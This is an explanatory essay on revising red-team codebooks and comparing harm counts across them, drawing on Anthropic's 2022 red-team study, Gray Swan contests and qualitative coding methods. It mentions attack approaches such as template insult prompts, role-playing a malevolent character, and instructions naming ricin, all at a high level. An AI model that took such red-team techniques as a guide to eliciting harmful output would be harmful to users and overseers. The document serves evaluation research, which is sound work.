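# Revising a red-team codebook and comparing harm counts across its versions

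## From red-team attempts to harm counts

A red-team codebook is a written set of labels for sorting attacks on an AI system by the kind of harm the attackers were trying to obtain. Organisations that test AI systems collect thousands of these attacks, sometimes millions, and count how many fall under each label, such as attempts to get advice on self-harm or to get hate speech. They also revise the labels as they collect new attacks. A revision can change the counts even when the attacks and the AI system stay the same, and a reader who sees only the counts from two dates cannot tell how much of the difference came from the relabelling.

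*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red teaming to military war-gaming, where a "red team" played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, and then to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines AI red teaming broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, most of them run by private companies, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, and no standard for what to publish afterwards. Some teams ran a single round, while others used the results of early rounds to decide what to test next. A codebook gets revised between counts when there are repeated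 rounds.

### Attempts, codes and counts

An *attempt* is one effort by a red teamer to make an AI system behave harmfully, usually recorded as a conversation transcript. In the latest public contest on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website where the testing company Gray Swan publishes safety results for AI models, an attempt is instead a single user message, so a conversation with ten user messages counts as ten attempts there and one in this report.

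A *code* is a defined label that a coder, either a person or a language model, attaches to an attempt. A *harm category* is a code, or a group of codes, that names a kind of harm. The *codebook* is the written list of codes with their definitions, examples, and rules for what each code includes and excludes. The rules matter more than the names, because a reader can't tell from the name "self-harm" alone whether the code covers requests for a starvation diet. Coders rewrite the rules when they meet cases that do not fit, so it helps to specify the *codebook version*, which is the exact state of the codebook used to code a given attempt.

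The *harm count* is the number of attempts carrying a given harm code, and the *share* is that count divided by all attempts coded. If coders go through 800 attempts and mark 40 as self-harm, the count is 40 and the share is 5%. The *attack success rate* is the fraction of attempts that obtained the harmful behaviour. If 10 of those 40 succeeded, the success rate within the category is 25%. If the next round also has 800 attempts, with 80 marked as self-harm and 10 of those successful, the count and the share double, but the success rate within the category halves to 12.5%.

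Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 reported a success rate. They also found that the rate depends on the evaluator. When they ran eight automated evaluators on the same 520 Llama-3 responses to attacks, one gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human labeller gave 5.0%. Some of the disagreement came from the categories the evaluators used. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which gave the 7.7% figure, has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed across the two models tested were answers to misinformation requests. The list of harms can therefore affect a success rate as well as a harm count.

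### Why people want the figures

One reason to count harms is to decide what to fix. For example, Anthropic's September 2022 memo *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that, in the company's own data, red teamers judged their attacks involving misinformation more successful than those involving digital piracy. Anthropic suggested that developers could use such findings to direct monitoring and mitigation to the weakest areas. Developers who do so are assuming that the labels "misinformation" and "piracy" cover the same conversations each time someone applies them.

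Another use is tracking a product from release to release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic compared the model's results on a standard set of safety evaluations with those of its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and called the comparison mixed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that people routinely use attack success rates in this way, to claim that a mitigation worked or that one system is more vulnerable than another. They argue that the rates often cannot support such claims. In their account, a comparison is meaningful if the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Changing the harm definitions between two measurements can break the first condition even when the second holds.

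Outsiders also want to compare developers, and now do so on a large scale. Gray Swan's public contests have produced 8.5 million red-teaming conversations since September 2024. In the newest, held in November 2026, participants broke the tested models in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a competing measure, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones.

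Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan both have areas for data protection, human-AI interaction, bias and harmful content. But Artificial Analysis puts chemical and biological weapons under "Content", with self-harm and child safety, whereas Gray Swan gives chemical and biological risks their own areas, outside "Harmful content". Totals for the two content areas would therefore count different harms. The Artificial Analysis index currently leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, but the company intends to add them in a future release.

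### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The study behind the 2022 memo is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022). Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, it was the only one that ended with the publication of a full set of attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attempts from 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. The instructions asked workers to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". Workers received a short list of example topics and otherwise chose their own. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, cite this wording as the open-ended extreme. At the other extreme, instructions name a single risk area and list its subcategories.

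The assistant was one of twelve models, in three sizes and four types. The types were a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated sixteen answers and showed only the least harmful, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of which answers are better. The system assigned models at random, and workers did not know which they had. At every turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). By these self-ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined because it considered the concept too complex and subjective, and relied on the workers' judgement.

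Up to this point, no attempt had been assigned a harm category. Ganguli and colleagues describe their approach as bottom-up, meaning that they collected the attacks first and then worked out what they were about. They drew a random sample of 1,000 attempts, 500 against the largest prompted model and 500 against the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers read each transcript, rated the attempt's success on the same five-point scale, and attached up to 2 of 20 topic tags. Each tag is a code, and the list of 20 is the core of a codebook. The published data contain up to six tags per transcript, which is consistent with three reviewers attaching up to two tags each.

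This design limits what readers can conclude from the counts. Since one attempt can carry several tags, the counts for all 20 tags can add up to more than 1,000, and the shares to more than 100%. The self-harm count also depends on whether one reviewer or two must have chosen that tag. Anthropic had gathered 17,739 attempts against the prompted model and 3,081 against the RLHF model, so the reviewers saw about 3% of the first group, 16% of the second, and nothing from the other ten models. The sample's equal split suits a comparison between the two models, but it can't be scaled up to estimate the mix of harms in all 38,961 attempts.

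The tags themselves came from published taxonomies of language-model harms, from the content moderation guidelines that industry uses, and from a manual reading of the 100 most harmful conversations in the data. The five that reviewers used most were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
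- bullying and harassment

Non-violent unethical attacks succeeded more often than the other four kinds, which Ganguli and colleagues thought might be because these attacks are subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse were among the less common tags. The order of the most common tags is somewhat uncertain, because a conversation in which the assistant produces a racist insult could plausibly count as discrimination, hate speech or bullying, and a reviewer can give only two tags. A sentence of guidance on which to prefer could change the order.

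The tag "Other" was also common. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be comprehensive, and suggested combining a taxonomy drawn up in advance with categories found in the data. "Other" may have been common partly because they chose the topics by reading the most harmful conversations, then applied the tags to a random sample, in which many attacks had presumably failed or aimed at something milder. They also knew that the attacks had gaps. For instance, nobody in the crowd had asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python, and the team thought that domain experts might have tried it. A second round with different red teamers would have been a good reason to review the 20 tags.

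### How far the raters agreed

A count is only as steady as the judgements under it, and Ganguli and colleagues measured how steady one kind of judgement was. They used Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters who each put the same items into categories. Raw agreement would flatter the raters, because people who assign ratings at random still match some of the time. Kappa removes that part:

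κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, which is the fraction of rater pairs that gave an item the same rating, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa on the five-point scale was 0.32 with four raters per attempt, the original attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to two values, success for a 3 or 4 and failure for anything lower. Some rise is expected, because the standard form of Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as the same degree of disagreement as a 0 against a 4, while the two-value version counts a 3 and a 4 as agreement. Leaving out the attacker, who knew what the attack was meant to achieve, raised the two-value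 figure to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues called the agreement "poor to fair".

If the raters called 35% of attempts successful, the rate the attackers reported for the whole collection, chance agreement would be 0.35² + 0.65², or about 0.55. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that two raters picked at random agreed on roughly 77% of attempts.

Later work has reported higher agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated the harmfulness of model responses on a five-point scale, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799. The difference from 0.32 is weak evidence that people have become better at the task, because alpha, though related to the earlier coefficient, can count close ratings as partial agreement, and because the participants judged how harmful a response was, not whether an attack had worked. Agreement also varied with the model under test, from 0.534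 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.818 for GPT-4o. Such coefficients tend to drop when nearly all ratings are the same, so a model that refuses almost everything can produce a low figure even when raters seldom disagree.

All three of Anthropic's kappas measure agreement on whether an attack succeeded, not on how it was tagged. Three reviewers could agree completely that an attack had worked and still each tag it differently, as hate speech, discrimination or "Other". The kappa of 0.49 therefore does not show that the self-harm count, or any other count in the study, is reliable.

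Anthropic published the data in August 2022 and said it would not update them, so the 1,000 tagged attempts keep their original tags. But suppose the company had run a second round a year later, after revising the 20 tags by splitting "Other" into more useful categories and rewriting a few definitions, and the self-harm count had doubled. More people might have tried to get such material from the model, or the new definition might have covered conversations that the first reviewers would have tagged "Other". The two sets of counts alone would not show which explanation was right, so they could not support a conclusion about the attacks or the models.

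## Constant comparison and memos

Ganguli and colleagues suggested supplementing a ready-made taxonomy with categories found in the data. Sociologists had worked out a procedure for finding such categories in the 1960s. Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss studied how hospital staff dealt with dying patients, then developed *grounded theory*, which builds an explanation from observations instead of testing one chosen beforehand. Its central practice, *constant comparison*, is to check each new case against earlier cases with the same code and change the code when they do not fit together. Glaser set out the steps in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965), and he and Strauss reprinted them as a chapter of *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967).

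Glaser described a field in which researchers who wanted to test a hypothesis coded all the relevant material before analysing it, while those who wanted new ideas read the material and made notes without coding it systematically. Glaser proposed coding and analysing together, so that the categories keep changing during coding. This suits a team that does not yet know what it will find, but is less suited to counting. Glaser wrote that researchers could not use the method both to discover a theory and to test it, partly because they stop coding cases that teach them nothing new.

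Red teams usually want a codebook rather than a theory. Charmaz (2012), in *The Power and Potential of Grounded Theory*, notes that many researchers likewise take up the method's coding and memo-writing, but few construct theories. She advises them to use what works but to be aware of what they claim.

### From first labels to a codebook

Coding begins with provisional labels. Charmaz (2006), in *Constructing Grounded Theory*, recommends working quickly through small pieces of material, line by line for an interview, and naming actions rather than topics. In red teaming, the topic "banking" would cover both a request for a forged bank letter and a question about how to dispute a charge, while the action "forging a bank letter" would cover only the request. Later, in what Charmaz calls focused coding, the researcher picks the most telling or most frequent labels and tests them on a much larger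 body of material.

Glaser's basic rule is that researchers should compare each incident they code with earlier incidents in the same category. They can often do this from memory. In the hospital study, the category "social loss" came from nurses' remarks about dying patients, such as "He was so young". By comparing the remarks, the researchers noticed that nurses regarded some deaths as greater losses than others, that care tended to follow this judgement, and that nurses revised it as they learned about a patient's work or marriage. Glaser calls such features the *properties* of a category. Once the researchers knew the properties, they compared each new incident with those instead of with every earlier incident. In a codebook, the properties supply the definition and the rules for what to include and exclude.

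Comparison can also show that the wording of a label is wrong. In one account that Charmaz coded, a woman said her daughter had complained of having to hear about her mother's illness from a neighbour. Charmaz first coded this as "receiving news indirectly", then changed it to "receiving second-hand news" because the neutral wording had lost the daughter's anger and sense of being slighted.

The next step is to group codes. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, give the example of a patient who rests between shaving and bathing, which a researcher might label "pacing". Other patients medicate themselves or watch their diets. All of them are trying to control an illness, so the researcher can group these codes under "Self Strategies for Controlling Illness". Corbin and Strauss insist that this heading becomes a category only after the researcher finds out when people use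 such strategies, what the strategies require and what follows from them. Similarly, if a red team puts forgery and impersonation under the heading "deception", its coders have no basis for deciding whether a fake letter for a film prop belongs there until the team writes down what the two have in common.

Researchers also look for cases that do not fit their ideas. Glaser and Strauss found that nurses judged social loss mainly by age, then met an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality". Corbin and Strauss advise asking what was different about such a case and revising the idea to allow for that condition, rather than discarding the idea. In a codebook, the revision is often a new exclusion or a rule for borderline attempts.

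A category is *saturated* when new cases stop revealing new properties of it. Charmaz warns that researchers often claim saturation when they have only heard the same stories repeatedly, perhaps because they kept asking the same questions. A red team could make the same mistake if it kept giving similar people the same instructions.

The founders of the method later disagreed about how much structure a researcher should bring to the data. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* dates their split to a 1990 textbook by Strauss and Juliet Corbin, which Glaser answered in 1992 with a book subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*. According to a chapter in *The SAGE Handbook of Grounded Theory*, the original idea that categories would emerge through comparison was hard to put into practice, and methodologists revised it several times. Charmaz's middle position seems the most useful for red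 teams. She allows researchers to start from existing concepts but requires them to drop any that do not help them understand the material. A label taken from a published taxonomy, such as "hate speech", would stay in the codebook only if coders found it helped them sort actual attempts.

### Six attempts and three memos

Glaser's other rule is to stop coding and write a memo. He found that after coding for the same category three or four times, an analyst is torn between thinking about the category and concentrating on the next incident, and that writing the thoughts down relieves the conflict. Corbin and Strauss want analysts to write memos from the first coding session to the end of the research, because nobody can remember all the changes.

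In grounded theory, researchers write memos mostly to think. Charmaz gives each one a title, defines the code, copies in raw material, and marks which parts are guesses. She treats them as private and warns that researchers write less freely when a supervisor will evaluate the result. For a codebook, a *memo* is something narrower, a dated note of why someone created, changed or dropped a code. Colleagues will need to read these notes, so a red team may benefit from keeping them separate from its coders' rough thinking.

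In the following invented example, a coder receives six attempts in order.

| Attempt | What the red teamer asked for | First label | Label after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cruel joke about a colleague who failed a driving test | mockery | mocking an individual |
| 2 | A fake bank letter showing savings the red teamer does not have | forged bank letter | forged document |
| 3 | A cruel joke about people from a particular region | mockery | demeaning a group |
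| 4 | A fake doctor's note for a day off work | forged medical note | forged document |
| 5 | Agreement that the chatbot is the only friend the user needs | none fits | encouraging dependence |
| 6 | A cruel joke about a colleague's regional accent | mockery | demeaning a group |

The first two requests have little in common, so the coder gives them separate labels. The joke about a region resembles the joke about the driving test, so the coder labels both "mockery". The coder first gives the doctor's note its own label, then compares it with the bank letter and finds that the two codes are nearly the same.

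> 4 March. I merged "forged bank letter" and "forged medical note" into "forged document". The bank letter (attempt 2) and the doctor's note (attempt 4) differ only in who supposedly signed them. In both, the red teamer wants a document that someone else will take as genuine. The new code covers any document that falsely claims to come from an institution or a professional, but not blank templates or documents marked as samples. I am unsure whether a letter forged to get money belongs with a note forged to get a day off, and will look again if more financial cases come in.

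No existing label fits the fifth attempt, in which the red teamer writes as a lonely user, calls the chatbot their only friend, and asks it to agree that they need nobody else.

> 5 March. I created the code "encouraging dependence" for attempt 5. The request does not insult or deceive anyone else, and any harm would fall on the user. The code covers attempts to make the chatbot discourage human contact or claim to replace it, but not users who only say that they are lonely. It is provisional because it has only one case so far. I will look for users who treat the chatbot as a friend but do not ask it to replace other people.

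Prompted by the last sentence, the coder looks for a case that does not fit. Suppose a later user calls the chatbot their best friend and asks for help inviting a neighbour to dinner. The wording is similar to that of the fifth attempt, but the user is trying to see more of other people. The coder does not apply the code to this case, and adds it to the codebook as an example of what the code does not cover.

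The joke about the accent is the third case of "mockery", and it exposes a difference that the coder had passed over.

> 6 March. I split "mockery" into "mocking an individual" and "demeaning a group". The driving-test joke (attempt 1) is about one person's failure. The region joke (attempt 3) insults everyone from there. The accent joke (attempt 6) names one colleague, but it ridicules how a whole region speaks. "Demeaning a group" applies whenever the insult depends on belonging to a group, even if the joke names one person. I decided against giving attempt 6 both codes because every joke of this kind would then count twice.

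Corbin and Strauss say that precision increases when comparison leads a researcher to divide a concept in this way. But division is not always an improvement, and another careful coder could have organised the six attempts differently, such as by sorting the forgeries by what the red teamer hoped to gain. Glaser said that the method does not guarantee that two analysts working independently on the same data will reach the same results. Corbin and Strauss were more hopeful. They expected an investigator with the same theoretical perspective, the same general rules and similar conditions to arrive at the same general scheme. Even on their view, two red teams with different concerns could build different codebooks from identical attempts. A memo records the reasons for a choice and the attempts that prompted it, but it cannot settle which codebook is better.

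### A grounded theory of red teaming

Inie, Stray and Derczynski used grounded theory to study red teaming itself in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a 2023 preprint published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when many people were sharing ways to get round its restrictions. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, students, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the team approached agreed to take part.

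The team began analysis with the first interview, as the method requires. They had not planned to ask for live demonstrations of attacks, but made them a priority in later interviews after seeing in the first one how much concrete examples helped.

The coding took four rounds. Two of the researchers annotated three interviews together. One of those interviewees then joined them as a third coder, because they thought his knowledge would be valuable, and the three divided ten more interviews among themselves. Next they annotated two interviews together, discussed their differences, and wrote descriptions of many of the tags. The first author then coded the remaining 13 alone.

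This produced 265 tags attached to more than 2,000 passages. Inie and colleagues call the tags "messy", and some clearly overlap. For example, "harms" and "specific harm" are separate tags, as are "fun" and "entertainment". The team clustered the tags into 16 categories, such as motivation, community and concerns, plus a group of uncategorised tags. They then revisited the categories, tags and interviews to develop a theory of why and how people attack language models, which includes 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

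The researchers' choice of name for the activity shows how much they contributed to their categories. When they asked interviewees what they called it, six said "prompt engineering" and only four said "red teaming". Beyond the common terms, at least 18 others came up, including "alchemy" and "scrying". The team chose "LLM red teaming" because it matched five characteristics from the interviews: people doing it sought out limits, were not malicious, worked by hand, depended on a community, and needed what the team termed an "alchemist mindset". Interviewees also used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, and the team mostly excluded these uses or tagged them separately.

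Inie and colleagues coded interviews about attacks rather than the attempts themselves. Their tags describe motives, metaphors and tactics, and one passage might concern several attacks or none, so the tags can't be used to count self-harm attempts. The team contrast their work with an earlier study that sorted 78 jailbreak prompts into ten patterns, and they mostly avoid saying how many interviewees held a given view. A red team can use the study's record of the order in which the work was done. The researchers had annotated 15 of the 28 interviews before they wrote the tag descriptions, and a single coder handled the rest. Revisiting the material later helped them refine the theory, but that is different from recoding the first 15 interviews tag by tag.

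### Several codebook versions in one round

A red team that revises its codebook while coding has the same problem. It judges the early attempts with a less developed codebook than the later ones, so even a single round mixes codebook versions. In the six-attempt example, a coder who never went back to the earlier attempts would count only the joke about the accent as "demeaning a group". The joke about the region also qualifies but would keep its old label, "mockery".

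The error can be large when a coder adds a code late. Suppose a coder works through 800 attempts in order, creates "encouraging dependence" at attempt 401, and finds 12 cases in the second half. If such attempts were equally common throughout, the first half contains about 12 more under other labels, and the reported count is about half of what it should be. If the team had tested one model in the first half and another in the second, all the recorded cases would belong to the second model, and a reader might conclude that it attracted a new kind of attack. Shuffling the attempts before coding would prevent that mistake, though the total would still be too low. A fixed list, such as Anthropic's 20 tags, keeps the codebook the same within a round, but coders must put unforeseen cases under "Other".

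Charmaz widened the definition of one of her codes partway through her own research. She first used "identifying moment" for scenes in which someone's remark gave a chronically ill person a shocking picture of who they had become. In one, a woman told Charmaz, in front of her husband, that he could no longer lecture because of his speech problems. Some years later, an assistant in a care home pointed Charmaz to Mary, a resident, as "one of the smart ones". Six other residents lowered their heads, while Mary looked proud. Charmaz then extended the code to positive moments. Anyone counting identifying moments across her notes would have had to recheck the older notes for positive moments, which the original code did not cover.

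For large studies, Glaser advised against going back to recode everything when a new category appears after hundreds of pages of coding. Instead, he said, the analyst should code for the new category from that point on, perhaps for a few hundred pages, and see whether it becomes saturated. If it does, there is no need to go back, because the missed cases would probably change the theory very little. If it does not, and the category is central to the theory, the analyst should return to the earlier material.

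This advice is sensible for building a theory, but not for counting harms. Another case of "encouraging dependence" still adds one to the total, even though it may add nothing to a settled definition. Glaser advised analysts to leave repetitive cases of a saturated category uncoded, but added in an endnote that anyone who also wants to count incidents must code them.

Corbin and Strauss do not normally count either, since a researcher who is counting may overlook something new. They say a researcher can still count specific events later, from systematic field notes. In *Constructing Grounded Theory*, Charmaz says that researchers can return to old data and code them again, but she recommends this mainly as a source of new ideas.

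None of these authors asks for complete recoding as a routine step, because they aim to develop concepts. But a red team that wants a count for the round has to choose one codebook version and apply it to every attempt, including the ones it coded first. Good memos reduce the work. Coders can merge the two forgery codes by changing labels, without rereading any attempts. To split "mockery", they have to reread every attempt with that label. A new code such as "encouraging dependence" takes the most work, because it might apply to any earlier attempt, whatever its current label.

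## What a red-team count measures, and whether to count at all

Some qualitative researchers would advise a red team not to count its codes, even if it applied one codebook version to every attempt. They regard codes as interpretations and think that frequencies can mislead readers about them. Another objection is that red teamers choose what to try, so a harm count depends on their interests, instructions and pay as well as on the model's weaknesses.

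### The case against counting codes

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for finding patterns in interviews and other texts. In *One size fits all?*, the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke sort these methods into three groups. In "coding reliability" approaches, researchers settle a codebook early, have several people apply it independently, and measure how much they agree. "Codebook" approaches also use a written framework, but researchers can often refine it along the way and do not usually treat agreement as a mark of quality. In Braun and Clarke's own "reflexive" approach, a researcher, often working alone, codes the material without a framework and develops themes from the codes. Braun and Clarke treat the researcher's perspective as a resource for the analysis, not a bias to remove.

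Applied to a red-team codebook, their position suggests this argument:

1. Codes that researchers build by comparing cases are interpretations, and they are supposed to develop as the work goes on.
2. A frequency means something only if the category stays fixed and any trained coder would apply it in the same way.
3. Frequencies from such coding therefore mean little.

Braun and Clarke write about reflexive analysis and do not make the argument in this form. They also object when researchers cite them to justify using constant comparison. But their view of codes carries over reasonably well, because they say in the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* that their coding is somewhat like the initial coding in grounded theory.

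The same answers explain why they avoid numbers. They suspect that researchers report numbers partly out of anxiety that a qualitative analysis will look made up. They also say that frequency does not determine value, since a point that few people raise may be the most useful one for the research question. Finally, interview counts are hard to interpret. If 12 of the 20 men in an interview study expressed some view, the other eight may have disagreed with it or may never have discussed it. Survey proportions are easier to interpret because all respondents choose from the same options. Clarke, Callaghan and colleagues also argue, in the supplement to *Being really confidently wrong*, a study of unsuitable demands from peer reviewers, that frequency claims lack a theoretical justification unless researchers collected the data in a structured way.

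Braun and Clarke reject agreement statistics too. In their view there is no single accurate way to code a text, so a high score shows only that two people have learned to code alike. They add that codebooks often produce rather superficial codes, because several people must be able to apply them identically.

### Settling the categories first

Content analysts, who turn texts into data by sorting them into categories, take nearly the opposite view. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff expects coders to work from agreed instructions, and warns that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. Krippendorff accepts that coders interpret. AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, a summary of Krippendorff's textbook, quotes him as saying that "all reading of texts is qualitative", even when features of the text are later converted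 into numbers. His main concern is whether other people, given the same instructions and texts, would produce the same data.

On this view, a red team would finish its definitions, have at least two coders apply them separately to the same sample, and calculate their agreement. If agreement was too low, the team would rewrite the definitions and test them on new attempts, and it would start counting only after passing the test. Krippendorff's customary minimum is an alpha of 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Anthropic's best kappa for attack success, 0.55, would fall below both, and can be compared with them because kappa and alpha are almost identical for yes-or-no ratings of a large sample. But the thresholds are conventions, and Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, follow Krippendorff in holding that the agreement a study needs depends on its purpose.

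The coders must also work independently. Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* says that researchers who build a codebook by discussing each case until they agree cannot get a reliability figure from those cases. They need to set aside fresh material and code it before discussing it. Independence matters because power relations, pressure to conform and bargaining can shape what a team agrees on, as Halpin explains in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*. If a junior coder gives way to the head of the red team, their agreement is weak evidence that the definition is clear.

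Other researchers fall between these positions and recommend agreement statistics for some studies but not others. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, examined 251 qualitative papers from two conferences on how people use computers. Only 32 reported such a statistic, including 6 of the 44 that mentioned grounded theory and 10 of the 27 that mentioned a codebook. They say grounded theory rarely, if ever, requires one, because its codes are an interim product toward a theory. They see a strong case for one if the findings depend on frequency counts, and say it may also help when researchers compare how common two topics are. The Virginia Tech page cites them, along with O'Connor and Joffe (2020), for the view that not every study should report one.

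McDonald and colleagues followed this advice in their own work. To select papers, they judged whether qualitative methods were central, secondary or absent in each of 650 candidates. Two of them coded 30 papers without disagreeing, then coded 70 more and reached a kappa of 0.849. They discussed the seven disagreements and divided up the remaining papers. They did not calculate agreement on whether a paper reported a reliability statistic, because checking for one took almost no interpretation. A red team could likewise focus on testing agreement for codes such as "encouraging dependence", and spend little time testing it for whether an attempt included an image.

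### How well the argument holds

Codes develop while a team is building them, but the team can keep revising its working codebook and freeze a copy for the count. Braun and Clarke could reply that the frozen copy will be shallower, and they would be partly right. Coders may need the whole conversation to judge whether a chatbot is encouraging dependence, but under pressure to agree, they may start looking for the words "only friend" instead.

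The loss matters less for most harm categories, because they are closer to Braun and Clarke's topics than to their themes. A theme is a pattern of shared meaning, while a topic only gathers whatever people said about a subject, roughly as "self-harm" does for attempts. Braun and Clarke consider codebook approaches better suited to summarizing topics, and say they also work well in applied research, where teams have to answer set questions by a deadline. Many red teams work this way. Their objection therefore applies strongly to counting the codes of an open-ended, interpretive analysis, but much less to counting in general.

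The requirement that a category stay fixed is sound, at least for the duration of a count. The requirement that coders be interchangeable is too strict, because a single careful coder can produce a count that helps a team plan its work, although outsiders would not know whether someone else would have reached the same figure. It is also too lenient, because Braun and Clarke are right that agreement does not establish accuracy. If a trainer told two coders to leave starvation diets out of "self-harm", contrary to the written definition, they could agree perfectly and both report too few cases.

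Matching totals do not establish agreement, either. Suppose two coders each mark 40 of 800 attempts as self-harm, but only 20 of these are the same attempts:

| | Second coder: self-harm | Second coder: not self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: self-harm** | 20 | 20 |
| **First coder: not self-harm** | 20 | 740 |

Suppose two coders each apply the self-harm label to 40 of 800 attempts, but only 20 of those attempts get the label from both. They agree on 760 attempts, or 95%, mostly because many attempts obviously have nothing to do with self-harm. Chance agreement would be 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. The published count would be 20 if the team requires both coders to choose the label, 60 if it requires only one, or 40 if it uses one coder's labels. A team that publishes counts should therefore test agreement separately for each category,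 because a good average across the codebook can hide a rare category in which each coder labels only about half the cases the other does.

The conclusion that frequencies mean little holds if the codebook is still changing or nobody has checked how coders apply it. It does not follow for a frozen codebook that has passed an independent test, though two of Braun and Clarke's other points still apply. Frequency does not measure importance, since one usable recipe for a toxin may be worse than 200 insults. And a gap in the data is as hard to interpret in red teaming as in interviews. If nobody attacked a model in a certain way, the model might resist such attacks or fail at once.

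### Who the attackers were

In Anthropic's 2022 collection, about 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. They averaged over 600 attacks each, compared with about 28 for everyone else. If one of the 50 had preferred a different subject, hundreds of attacks could have moved from one harm category to another without any change in the models or the codebook.

Pay may also have affected the mix. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only the group and the letter. A worker could produce dozens of attempts this way with little thought, and a coder would probably put most of them under hate speech. The 17 workers from another platform,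 Upwork, received $20 an hour and had less reason to hurry.

The instructions had a similar influence. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting subjects. This may partly explain why offensive language was among the most common tags and child abuse among the less common ones. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found that they could attack the models by asking them to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the published data. Ganguli and colleagues also note that domain experts who tested the image generator DALL·E 2 had reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category that the red-team study did not uncover or consider.

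They checked whether the prolific workers had distorted their main results, which compared how easily people could attack each model. The results held after they controlled for the number of attacks per worker and each worker's skill. This is reassuring about the comparison between models, because the system assigned models to workers at random, but not about the mix of harms, because workers picked their own topics.

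Concentration also makes shares less precise than the number of attempts suggests, since one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same person. A random sample of 1,000 attempts from the whole collection would contain about 16 by each of the 50 busiest workers. If every worker contributed 16 and ρ were 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 4. The sample would then estimate a share about as precisely as 250 attempts, each by a different person, and the margin of error on a 5% share would be about 2.7 percentage points instead of 1.4. Collecting more attempts from the same few people would do little to reduce that margin.

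### How instructions change the results

Feffer and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of wording in red-teaming instructions. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

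This gave 45 sets of instructions. For each one, the same language model wrote 100 attacks and refined them against five target models. That made 22,500 attacks in total, of which 20,812 produced usable results. An LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, scored each response out of 10, and the team counted 6 or more as a success.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
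|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The ranking of the harms depends on how detailed the instructions are. With broad instructions, the models looked weakest on psychological harm, but with narrower ones they looked weakest on autonomy. A developer who used the rates to decide what to fix first could reach either conclusion about the same five models.

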